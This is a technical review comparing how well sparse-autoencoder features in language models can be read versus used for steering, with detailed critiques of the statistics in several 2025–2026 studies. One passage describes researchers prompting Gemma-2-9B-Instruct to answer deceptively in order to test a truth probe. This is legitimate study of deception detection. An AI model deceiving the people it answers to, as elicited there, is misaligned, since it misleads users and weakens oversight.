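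A similar problem can remain even when the differences between natural activations span the whole space. Suppose natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin in a plane. Their differences span the plane, but adding a multiple of $\|x\|^2 - 1$ to the output function changes its slope in directions off the circle without changing its value anywhere on it. Predicting an edit's effect from natural activations therefore depends on whether they come close to the edited ones, and strong steering is designed to push activations well beyond their usual range.

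The proposition limits only what we can learn from activations and outputs on natural prompts. Anyone with access to the model can still calculate the gradient or run the intervention.

### Three ways a prediction from activations goes wrong

Ranking features by how well their activations predict an output doesn't show how much the output should change after an edit. To predict this, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's score. The score is the projection of the final token's activation vector onto the decoder direction. If the regression coefficient is 0.5 and an edit raises the average score by 2, the probe-implied change in the output, $\hat a(\Delta)$, is 1.

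Theorem 1 splits the error of this prediction into three terms. Write $g$ for the average gradient and $m$ for the slope of a least-squares regression of the output on all of $H$. Let $v$ be the change in $H$ that normally accompanies the edit's change in the score, which is the probe's pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense. The probe-implied change is then $v^\top m$. The attribution is $\bar u^\top g + e$, where $e$ is the covariance between the edit and the gradient across prompts. Subtracting one from the other gives

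$$\hat a - a = \underbrace{v^\top (m - g)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top g}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{e}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

In each of these examples from the paper, only one term is nonzero:

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | $+1$ | 1 | 3 | Stein residual, −2 |
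| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | $+(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable, 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance, −½ |

The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activations. For example, if $F = x^3$ is observed only at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the straight line through those two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at each. The residual is zero if the output is linear or the activations are normally distributed, but sparse activations are not normally distributed.

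The omitted-variable term comes from quantities that change together on natural text but not under the edit. In the $(X, X)$ example, regressing the output on the first entry gives a coefficient of 1, so the probe predicts that steering by $(1, 0)$ will raise the output by 1. The second entry always rises with the first on natural prompts, so the probe's pattern is $v = (1, 1)$. The output depends only on the second entry, so its gradient is $g = (0, 1)$. The edit $\bar u = (1, 0)$ does not change that entry, so its true effect is zero. The omitted-variable term is $(v - \bar u)^\top g = (0, 1)^\top (0, 1) = 1$, which is the whole error.

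An SAE trained on these activations would probably learn one feature with a decoder direction along $(1, 1)$, and steering with it would work. The example better fits cases where a dictionary splits a concept into several features that tend to be active together, only some of which affect the output. It also better fits cases where the model holds the same information at several tokens and the edit changes only one of them.

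The edit-gradient covariance is always zero for steering, since the edit is the same on every prompt. It matters for ablation, because a feature may be most active on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. In the last example, the gradient is 0 when the feature is inactive and 1 when its activation is 2, so the first-order effects of ablation are 0 and −2, which average −1. Ablation actually lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, for an average change of −½. The probe's estimate happens to match this change, while the attribution is twice as large. Attribution is an approximation, and its accuracy for edits of a realistic size has to be tested.

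### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to search for features whose activations predicted the log-probability of the correct answer, and another 1,755 to measure effects.

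For one of Guo and colleagues' prompts, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first in the search raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this case by a rule that required attribution to do better than the search, so it is only an illustration.

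Across all the features found by the search, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Forecasting the effect of a small steering step from the coefficient would therefore typically have given a value more than 20 times too large. Noise in the coefficients can't explain this gap, because in 20,000 simulations for each model where noise was the only source of the gap, the median ratio of attribution to coefficient was never as low as the one observed. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term both contributed, with median sizes between about 40% and 90% of the coefficient.

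Guo and colleagues checked the attributions by steering with 380 feature-task pairs, this time choosing features with large probe coefficients. The attribution matched the sign of the steering effect in every case and its size almost exactly. This is a weak test, because a gradient by definition gives the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

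Ablating one feature at a time is a harder test. When an ablation had any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, and probes did so in 17 to 35%. The probes seem to score below chance mainly because of how Guo and colleagues scored them. The probes read only the final token, so they predict no change for a feature that is inactive there, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. When Guo and colleagues averaged each feature's score or activation over all the prompt's tokens, the probes almost always predicted some change, but its direction was opposite to the attribution's in 16 to 54% of cases, and in about half of cases on the two Gemma models.

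Gradients predicted the size of the effect less reliably. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 0.6 for the Gemma models.

The linear estimate also gets worse as steering gets stronger. When the step was equal to a feature's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24% of the features found by the search. At five times the maximum, the share was 65 to 74%. These figures may understate the error, because Guo and colleagues averaged the effects of steering forwards and backwards, which cancels some of the curvature. Practical steering often uses steps several times the maximum. In the AxBench example about natural selection, Wu and colleagues used four times the maximum.

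Attribution also becomes less reliable for choosing features as the steering steps get larger. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each ranking put the feature with the largest steering effect first. With small steps, attribution was right in all 28, compared with four for the search statistic and 3.3 expected from random choice. At the maximum activation, attribution was right in 16, and at five times the maximum it was right in five, not much better than chance.

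They also ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations they tried. Attribution also had a larger effect than the original search in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was uncertain enough that it could be zero. These comparisons measure only the size of the effect, not whether it matches the features' names.

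Guo and colleagues planned in advance to compare attributions with coefficients, steer in small steps, and ablate single features. After seeing their main results, they designed the probes averaged over tokens, the steering at multiples of the maximum activation, and both tests of choosing features. The evidence that probes mispredict effects is therefore firmer than the evidence that attribution is a good way to choose features.

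### When reading and steering directions coincide

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study the last step of a language model, where a vector $\lambda$ for the text so far meets an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$:

$$P(y) \propto \exp\big(\lambda^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

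They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in that concept alone, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Suppose the differences between the unembedding vectors in each pair all point in the same direction, $r$. Then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = k\,\lambda^\top r$$

for some positive number $k$, so projecting $\lambda$ onto $r$ measures the concept. This is the reading direction.

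The steering direction, $t$, comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that change only the odds of the target concept. Park and colleagues prove that adding $t$ to $\lambda$ makes the target concept more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it, as language can vary independently of gender. They call such concepts causally separable. The steering direction must therefore have a positive product with the target concept's reading direction and a product of zero with the reading directions of causally separable concepts.

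The sensor example has the same structure. The filters for the signal and the noise are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The signal's pattern, $(1, 0)$, has a dot product of 1 with the signal's filter and 0 with the noise's filter. The signal's filter and pattern differ only because of the choice of coordinates. If we record $x_1 - x_2$ instead of $x_1$, the data become $(s, n)$, and the signal's filter and pattern are both $(1, 0)$.

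Park and colleagues show that a similar change of coordinates works for the last layer of a language model. They define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that puts causally separable concepts at right angles to each other. Under this inner product, a concept's reading and steering directions coincide. They estimate one from the other with

$$t = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} r$$

where the covariance is taken over the vocabulary. They also point out that training doesn't settle which coordinates to use, because many choices give exactly the same probabilities. The ordinary angle between a reading direction and a steering direction at this layer is therefore partly arbitrary.

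In LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, 26 of 27 concepts had a roughly consistent direction. Given the text "Long live the", adding the steering direction from male to female made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In a similar test, steering in this direction did not change the odds of "King" against "king", which is what the theory predicts for capitalisation.

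The experimental evidence for the geometry is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and related work, reports that the orthogonality they found occurs almost everywhere, even where it should not. Finding separable concepts at right angles is therefore weak evidence that the inner product has captured their meaning, though the theorem still follows from its assumptions.

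Park and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' results, because it rests on assumptions that Guo and colleagues don't make. One is that the output is a simple function of $\lambda$. At the last layer, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are exactly linear in $\lambda$, so there is no Stein residual and a gradient is accurate for a step of any size. Guo and colleagues worked with intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues say they do not address.

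Park and colleagues also take the reading direction from the unembedding vectors, so it already contains information about effects. Feature names and probes instead come from natural text, where a feature may be associated with an output it does not help produce.

The theorem also requires that the concepts can vary independently and that there are enough of them for their reading directions to span the whole space. In the $(X, X)$ example, no natural prompt changes one entry without the other, so no pair of contexts could reveal $(1, 0)$ as a steering direction. Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not imply that an SAE will learn the steering direction as one of its decoder directions.

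Many researchers assume that concepts have this linear structure. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work used the hypothesis mainly to justify tools such as probes, SAEs and steering vectors. Some evidence suggests that steering is predictable where the assumption is true. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites 2025 work by Bigelow and colleagues in which steering raised a concept's log-probability linearly, but adds that the effects are less clear where the geometry isn't linear.

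### Why a missing guarantee is not a trade-off

These results show that interpretability does not guarantee steerability, but not that the two properties oppose each other. In the $(X, X)$ example, the same feature with the same activations steers perfectly if the output is $x_1$, has no effect if it is $x_2$, and steers in the opposite direction if it is $3x_2 - 2x_1$. Proposition 1 allows all three cases, so it is compatible with a positive, zero or negative correlation across features. A theory in which the two properties do oppose each other would need a further assumption, for example that a dictionary has a limited number of features to divide between those that track the input and those that drive the output.

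The limited measurements in this work suggest a weak positive association. Guo and colleagues correlated their search statistic with the size of each feature's steering effect within each task. The median rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. These figures may be too low because they include only features that the search selected.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar pattern with a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE once by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to their activations. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.10. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than one.

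Tiwari and colleagues then ablated matched sets of features and counted how often the answer changed between "True" and "False". Ablating sets of 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random features. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Features near the top of both rankings were expected to have more effect, because they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer.

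A more informative comparison ranked features using only the probe and the features' activations. A probe's weights are a filter, so a feature may align with them because it helps to cancel noise. A well-aligned feature may also rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the 16 features best aligned with the probe's weights. The probe therefore did help to find features that affected the answer, once the ranking accounted for how active they were.

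## A comparison of 90 dictionaries across three language models

The correlations in the previous section compare features within one dictionary. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs, gave each an average interpretability score and an average steering score, and found a weak positive association between the two. They also reported that the association disappeared once they selected the features that steered best, which would mean that interpretability doesn't predict steering where control matters most. The evidence for the association is fairly good, but the claim that it disappears depends heavily on how they measured it. Some of the analysis changed between the first version, from October 2025, and the one published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

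### Training and scoring the dictionaries

The three models are Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Each dictionary is an SAE with 16,384 features that reads the residual stream at one middle layer of its model. The SAEs use five architectures, which differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. The ReLU version uses the sparsity penalty described in the first section. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. For each model and architecture, Wang and colleagues trained six SAEs, with L0 values of roughly 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820.

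The study scored 1,000 features from each dictionary with the SAEBench interpretability test and drew 100 of them at random for steering. A dictionary's interpretability and steering scores are the means of those 100 features' SAEBench and AxBench scores, with six steering coefficients per feature instead of AxBench's 14. The AxBench judge checks for the concept given by the description from the interpretability test, so a bad description can lower both scores and inflate the association between them.

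### Kendall's tau-b

To measure agreement between the two scores, Wang and colleagues use Kendall's tau-b, which depends only on how each score orders the dictionaries. Here is an invented example with four:

| Dictionary | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Four dictionaries make six pairs. In five of them, the more interpretable dictionary also steers better. The exception is B and C, where C is more interpretable but steers worse. The coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two scores agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It is 1 if both scores give the same order and −1 if they give opposite orders.

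The "b" refers to a correction for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\sqrt{(\text{pairs not tied on } x)(\text{pairs not tied on } y)}}$$

If C's steering score were 0.16, the same as B's, five pairs would agree, none would disagree and one would be tied. The coefficient would then be $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.91$. (The October version gave a formula without this correction, but its overall result is the same as the later one.)

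### A weak positive association

Across the 90 dictionaries, which make 4,005 pairs, tau-b between interpretability and steerability is 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the scores were normally distributed, this tau-b would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45. Someone who chose a dictionary for its interpretability would often miss the best one for steering, but would still do better than by choosing at random.

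Wang and colleagues then split the dictionaries into groups:

| Group | Tau-b | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 ≈ 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.0034 |
| L0 ≈ 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 0.07 |
| L0 ≈ 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 0.38 |
| L0 ≈ 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.37 |
| L0 ≈ 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 0.28 |
| L0 ≈ 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 | 0.07 |
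| Gated | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 | 0.26 |
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.02 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 | 0.04 |
| TopK | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.66 | 0.0008 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.53 | 0.02 |

These intervals come from the ICLR version. The October version's table also listed what it called confidence intervals for the groups, but those came from randomly shuffling the steering scores, so they show the range expected if there were no association. For an L0 of about 50, the table gave an estimate of 0.54 and an interval of −0.37 to 0.37, which doesn't contain the estimate, so it can't be a margin of error around it.

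Six of the 14 groups have a p-value below 0.05. A standard correction for 14 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0036, and only Qwen-2.5-3B and the sparsest dictionaries fall below it. The negative result for Gated SAEs could easily be due to chance, and its interval overlaps those of the other four architectures, so it is too weak to show that interpretability and steering conflict in Gated SAEs.

The pattern across sparsity levels is more convincing, because the association declines almost steadily from an L0 of 50 to 520 and the groups share no dictionaries. The decline may partly reflect the interpretability test, which itself changes with L0. At an L0 of 820, the average feature is active on 5% of tokens. The test passages are 21 tokens long, so if activations were spread evenly, about two thirds of the "random" passages would contain at least one activation of the feature. At an L0 of 50,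 only about 6% would. Both figures are probably too high, because real activations cluster and the test ignores the very weakest. Even so, the judge mostly has to recognise strong activations when the dictionary is sparse, and has to predict many weak ones as well when it is dense.

Despite the decline, dictionaries with a high L0 may still be useful for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen, who labelled their features differently, saw signs that SAEs with either low or high sparsity can steer. Rankings of dictionaries may also depend on how interpretability is tested. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in automated interpretability scores.

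### Mixed models and the role of L0

The sparsity and architecture groups mix all three language models, although Wang and colleagues describe their groups as matched on every design choice except the one under study. Each sparsity group has 15 dictionaries, five from each model, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare dictionaries from different models. In each architecture group, 108 of 153 pairs do. A difference between the models could therefore create or hide an association between interpretability and steerability. For example, the average steering score is 0.171 for Qwen-2.5-3B's dictionaries, 0.133 for Gemma-2-2B's and 0.142 for Gemma-2-9B's.

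The single-model groups avoid this problem, and their average tau-b is 0.33, slightly above the overall figure. Differences between the models therefore don't explain the positive association.

L0 may explain some of the correlation between interpretability and steerability, because a single-model group still contains dictionaries with L0 values from 50 to 820. In these experiments, interpretability was generally higher when fewer features were active. If sparser dictionaries were also better for steering, the two scores would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

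An appendix to the ICLR version has some evidence for this. It relates both scores to how well each dictionary reconstructs the model's activations, which generally improves as L0 rises. One measure of reconstruction is how much of its predictive accuracy the model keeps when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. This measure has a tau-b of −0.43 with interpretability and −0.24 with steering, so dictionaries that reconstructed activations less accurately tended to be both easier to interpret and better for steering.

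Controlling for L0 with Kendall's partial coefficient lowers the association between interpretability and steerability scores from 0.30 to 0.22. Comparing only dictionaries of similar L0 lowers it further, to an average of 0.17, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.36. L0 may account for close to half of the association, but these estimates are too imprecise to determine the share.

Wang and colleagues interpret the reconstruction results differently. They argue that interpretability and steerability differ because SAE training aims at accurate reconstruction, which makes features interpretable but doesn't make them useful for steering. Their own correlations don't fit this account well, because the dictionaries with better reconstruction were less interpretable. A shared dependence on reconstruction or L0 would also make the two scores correlate more strongly, so it helps to explain why they agree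 as much as they do, but not why they differ.

### Selecting features by the change in token confidence

An average over 100 random features includes many that nobody would choose for steering. Wang and colleagues suspected that these features might be responsible for the weak association, so they looked for a way to select better ones. Their selector measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, token confidence is

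$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{(j)}$$

The selector, $\Delta C_k$, is $C_k$ with the feature amplified minus $C_k$ without amplification. They measure it once per feature, on the token that follows "From my experience,".

The formula comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, who use it to pick out a model's more reliable chains of reasoning. For them, a high $C_k$ means that the model is confident. For Wang and colleagues, a low one does. Which reading is right depends on $k$ and on the distribution, as three invented examples show:

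| Next-token probabilities | $C_1$ | $C_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.999, the next four at 0.0001 each | 0.001 | 7.4 |
| Five tokens at 0.2 each | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.001 each | 6.9 | 6.9 |

With $k = 1$, the formula is the negative log-probability of the top token, so a low value means confidence. With $k = 5$, the value is high for both the most and the least confident distributions. The most confident distribution gets a high value because, as *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains, a model that puts nearly all the probability on one token leaves tiny probabilities for the others, and their logarithms are very negative. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that Fu and colleagues used $k = 20$ and that, for the kind of distribution they were working with, high values indicate confidence.

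For $k$ above 1, the sign of $\Delta C_k$ therefore doesn't show whether a feature made the model more or less certain. Ranking features by the absolute size of the change avoids interpreting the sign, but it can still miss large effects. A feature that turned the third distribution into the first would change the output completely, yet $C_5$ would rise only from 6.9 to 7.4.

This problem doesn't affect the main results, because Wang and colleagues used $k = 1$. A negative change then means that the top token became more likely, as they say. But the selector doesn't take into account which token is on top. If amplifying the knitting feature replaced "I" at a probability of 0.3 with "yarn" at 0.3, $\Delta C_1$ would be zero. A feature that made the model repeat a meaningless token with near certainty would get a large score.

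The paper also describes the intervention inconsistently. In the main text, the intervention leaves all other features unchanged, but in an appendix it keeps them at zero. If the decoded vector replaced the original activations, setting the other features to zero would remove most of the information about the prompt, and the change in confidence would partly reflect that loss.

### How much the selector improves steering

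Wang and colleagues compared their selector with the output score, which tracks only the tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours. The average steering scores were:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

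On these averages, the new selector beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. But the abstract and the conference's page for the paper both report an improvement of 52.52%.

The larger figure comes from subtracting percentage improvements measured relative to the unselected features. On Gemma-2-2B, the new selector improved on the unselected features by 146.28% and the output score improved on them by 74.87%, a difference of 71.41 percentage points. The differences for the other two models are 62.46 and 23.70 points, and the average of the three is 52.52. The new selector's average advantage over the output score is therefore about half the score of the unselected features, which is much lower than the score achieved by selecting with the output score.

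In Wang and colleagues' charts, their selector was ahead in only 12 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture, although they write that it did better across architectures. For Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score.

A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues used the steering results to choose among sets of features. For each dictionary, they ranked features by $\Delta C_1$ and formed sets from both ends of the ranking, such as the top one, two, three, four or five features in each direction. They then measured each set's steering score and kept the best. This would raise the average score even if the ranking were random. Suppose one feature in ten scores 1.3 and the rest score zero, for an average of 0.13, close to the real figure for Gemma-2-2B. Drawing two features at random and keeping the better one would give an average of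 0.25. Real scores are probably less extreme, but Wang and colleagues had many more sets to choose from.

They would have needed to apply this step to random sets too to find out how much of the gain came from it. They report only that the new selector and the output score used sets of the same size. If the best set wasn't also kept for the output score, the comparison favours the new selector. Across the 90 dictionaries, the new selector's average lead of 0.079 is statistically significant (interval 0.026 to 0.131), but this test doesn't account for how the sets were chosen.

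*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026), a later study by two of the same researchers and a colleague, shows why random sets are a useful comparison. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 100 features at a time, chosen by how their activations differed between contrasting texts. They kept the top 50 and replaced the other 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these partly random sets steered better than the original 100. They did not test the token-confidence selector.

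The choice of $k$ also favours the new selector. Wang and colleagues tried four values on two models and kept $k = 1$ because it gave the best steering. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores for $k$ = 1, 3, 5 and 10 were 0.328, 0.264, 0.314 and 0.245. These scores show no clear trend, so some of the variation is probably noise. Even at the worst $k$ for each model, the selector beat the output score, but only by 5% on Gemma-2-2B and 3% on Qwen-2.5-3B.

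### Whether the correlation vanishes after selection

In the October version, Wang and colleagues tested whether selection helped more interpretable dictionaries more. They correlated each dictionary's interpretability with the percentage by which selection raised its steering score. Tau-b was −0.069, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07. They concluded that the association between interpretability and steering had fallen towards zero and could turn negative among the most useful features.

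A percentage gain is a poor measure of how well the selected features steer. A dictionary whose steering score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100%, although it steers better both before and after selection. The more interpretable dictionaries tended to start with higher steering scores, so the same improvement gave them a smaller percentage gain. They could therefore still steer better after selection even if the correlation between interpretability and percentage gain is near zero.

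The ICLR version corrects this by using the final steering score, which changes tau-b from slightly negative to 0.082 (interval −0.06 to 0.22, p = 0.26). This estimate is compatible with either no association or a modest positive one. The abstract still says that the correlation "can even become negative". The correlation is negative in four of the 14 groups, but none of the four is close to statistical significance. The only significant result is a positive correlation of 0.47 for TopK SAEs (p = 0.008).

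The fall from 0.298 to 0.082 may well mean that selecting good features weakens the link, but there are two reasons to expect some fall even if it doesn't. One is noise in the steering scores. The 0.298 coefficient uses scores averaged over 100 features, while the 0.082 coefficient uses scores that may depend on five features or even one. An average over five has 20 times the sampling variance of an average over 100, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero.

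The other reason is that the interpretability score is still the average for all 100 features. The analysis therefore tests whether dictionaries that are interpretable overall also contain a few features that steer very well. It does not test whether those few features are interpretable, which the claim about "the most effective steering features" would require.

### Averages and single features

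A correlation between dictionary averages also doesn't show which features to choose within a dictionary. Suppose dictionary A has two features, one with an interpretability of 0.7 and a steering score of 0.2, and the other with 0.9 and 0.1. Dictionary B has one with 0.8 and 0.3, and another with 1.0 and 0.2. On average, B is more interpretable (0.9 against 0.8) and better for steering (0.25 against 0.15), but within each dictionary the more interpretable feature steers worse. Interpretability and steering could also be positively related among the features within each dictionary, even if the dictionary averages don't show it.

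In the ICLR version, Wang and colleagues also plotted the interpretability and steering scores of all the features they had steered. Highly interpretable features had steering scores across the whole range, and the top quarter of features for steering included many with low interpretability, though in Qwen-2.5-3B the very best features for steering also tended to be more interpretable. Wang and colleagues call the two properties "nearly orthogonal" at the level of features, but they don't give a correlation coefficient.

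They also compared the steering scores of the most interpretable 10% of features with the average for all features. The scores were 35% lower on Gemma-2-2B, 19% lower on Gemma-2-9B and 10% higher on Qwen-2.5-3B. For the Gemma models, they were lower in nine of the ten combinations of model and architecture. Qwen's increase came almost entirely from its ReLU SAEs. These results have no confidence intervals, but the Gemma results are the most direct evidence in the paper of a real trade-off between interpretability and steering. Across dictionaries for the same two models, however, interpretability and steering were positively correlated.

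Part of the decline could come from the labels. One of the paper's examples, a feature labelled as the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions, has a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero. Such a narrow label makes it easy to predict which texts activate the feature, but it is hard to work the symbol naturally into an answer about something else. By contrast, a feature labelled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" has an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. When steered with this feature, the model wrote about The Body Shop planning to open a new branch. Almost any sentence contains a word for an action or process, so the high steering score may reflect the breadth of the label more than real control.

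Labels don't explain every case. Another feature with low interpretability, labelled "numerical values related to comparisons", scored 1.02 for steering, and its sample text is full of lengths and multiples. A feature for mathematical differentiation had a perfect interpretability score but scored zero for steering. It made the model repeat the phrase "Math and Science", which is related to the label, but the judge would not count that as success.

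Vague labels can produce a negative relationship between the interpretability and steerability scores, because they make activations harder to predict and the steering test easier to pass. To distinguish this from a real conflict between the two properties, researchers could check how often the judge finds each concept in text produced without steering. If a concept is usually present without steering, finding it in steered text is little evidence of the feature's effect.

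In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI research agents found features whose activations separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered reliably. This doesn't show that good detectors steer worse than other features, because reliable steering may be rare among all features.

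## Choosing individual features by what they detect or by what they change

Researchers who want to steer a model with an SAE usually choose a feature by what it detects. They look for one whose label matches the concept, or one that is active on texts containing it. AxBench, published in January 2025, was the first large test of this practice, and the results were poor. Wu and colleagues reported average steering scores of 0.191 and 0.140 out of 2 for SAE features at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 and 1.072 for prompting the model to include the concept.

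Several groups have since tried to narrow this gap by choosing features for their effects. They have had some success, though less than the headline figures suggest, and they have rarely checked how interpretable the chosen features are.

### Better detectors that steer no better

The low scores could mean that the labels pointed to the wrong features. Wu and colleagues tested this by choosing features from examples instead. For each concept, they collected 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not, and picked the feature whose highest activation best separated the two groups. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over four layers, two in each Gemma-2 model, the results were:

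| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |

Features chosen by detection detected concepts much better than features chosen by label, but steered no better. The linear probe detected concepts better still but steered worse, which fits the earlier point that a probe's weights are a filter and not a pattern. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they picked the features with the largest probe coefficients. In 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the model, a small steering step moved the answer in the opposite direction to the coefficient's prediction.

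ReFT-r1 shows that the same direction can be used for both detection and steering. It learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, and trains that direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. The resulting directions detect about as well as the probe's and steer more than five times as well. An SAE's directions are already fixed when the search for a feature begins, so the search can succeed only if the dictionary contains a suitable direction and the selection method can identify it.

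### Two scores from one list of tokens

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had mostly tested the wrong features. The paper proposed two scores, one for how closely a feature follows the input and one for how strongly it drives the output. Both start from $\ell$, the list of the 20 tokens that rank highest when the logit lens is applied to the feature's decoder direction.

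For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature and note the token in each where it is most active. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the fraction that also appear on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature. They then find the token on the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

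$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank has little effect on the score in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996. After a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{normal}}$ is usually close to zero. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely token on the list. If amplifying the invented knitting feature gave "yarn" a probability of 0.4, the feature would score about 0.4.

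One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has a list of variants of "primary". It is most active on those same tokens, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect at low and medium strengths. At high strength, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength made the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, the model repeated "hair".

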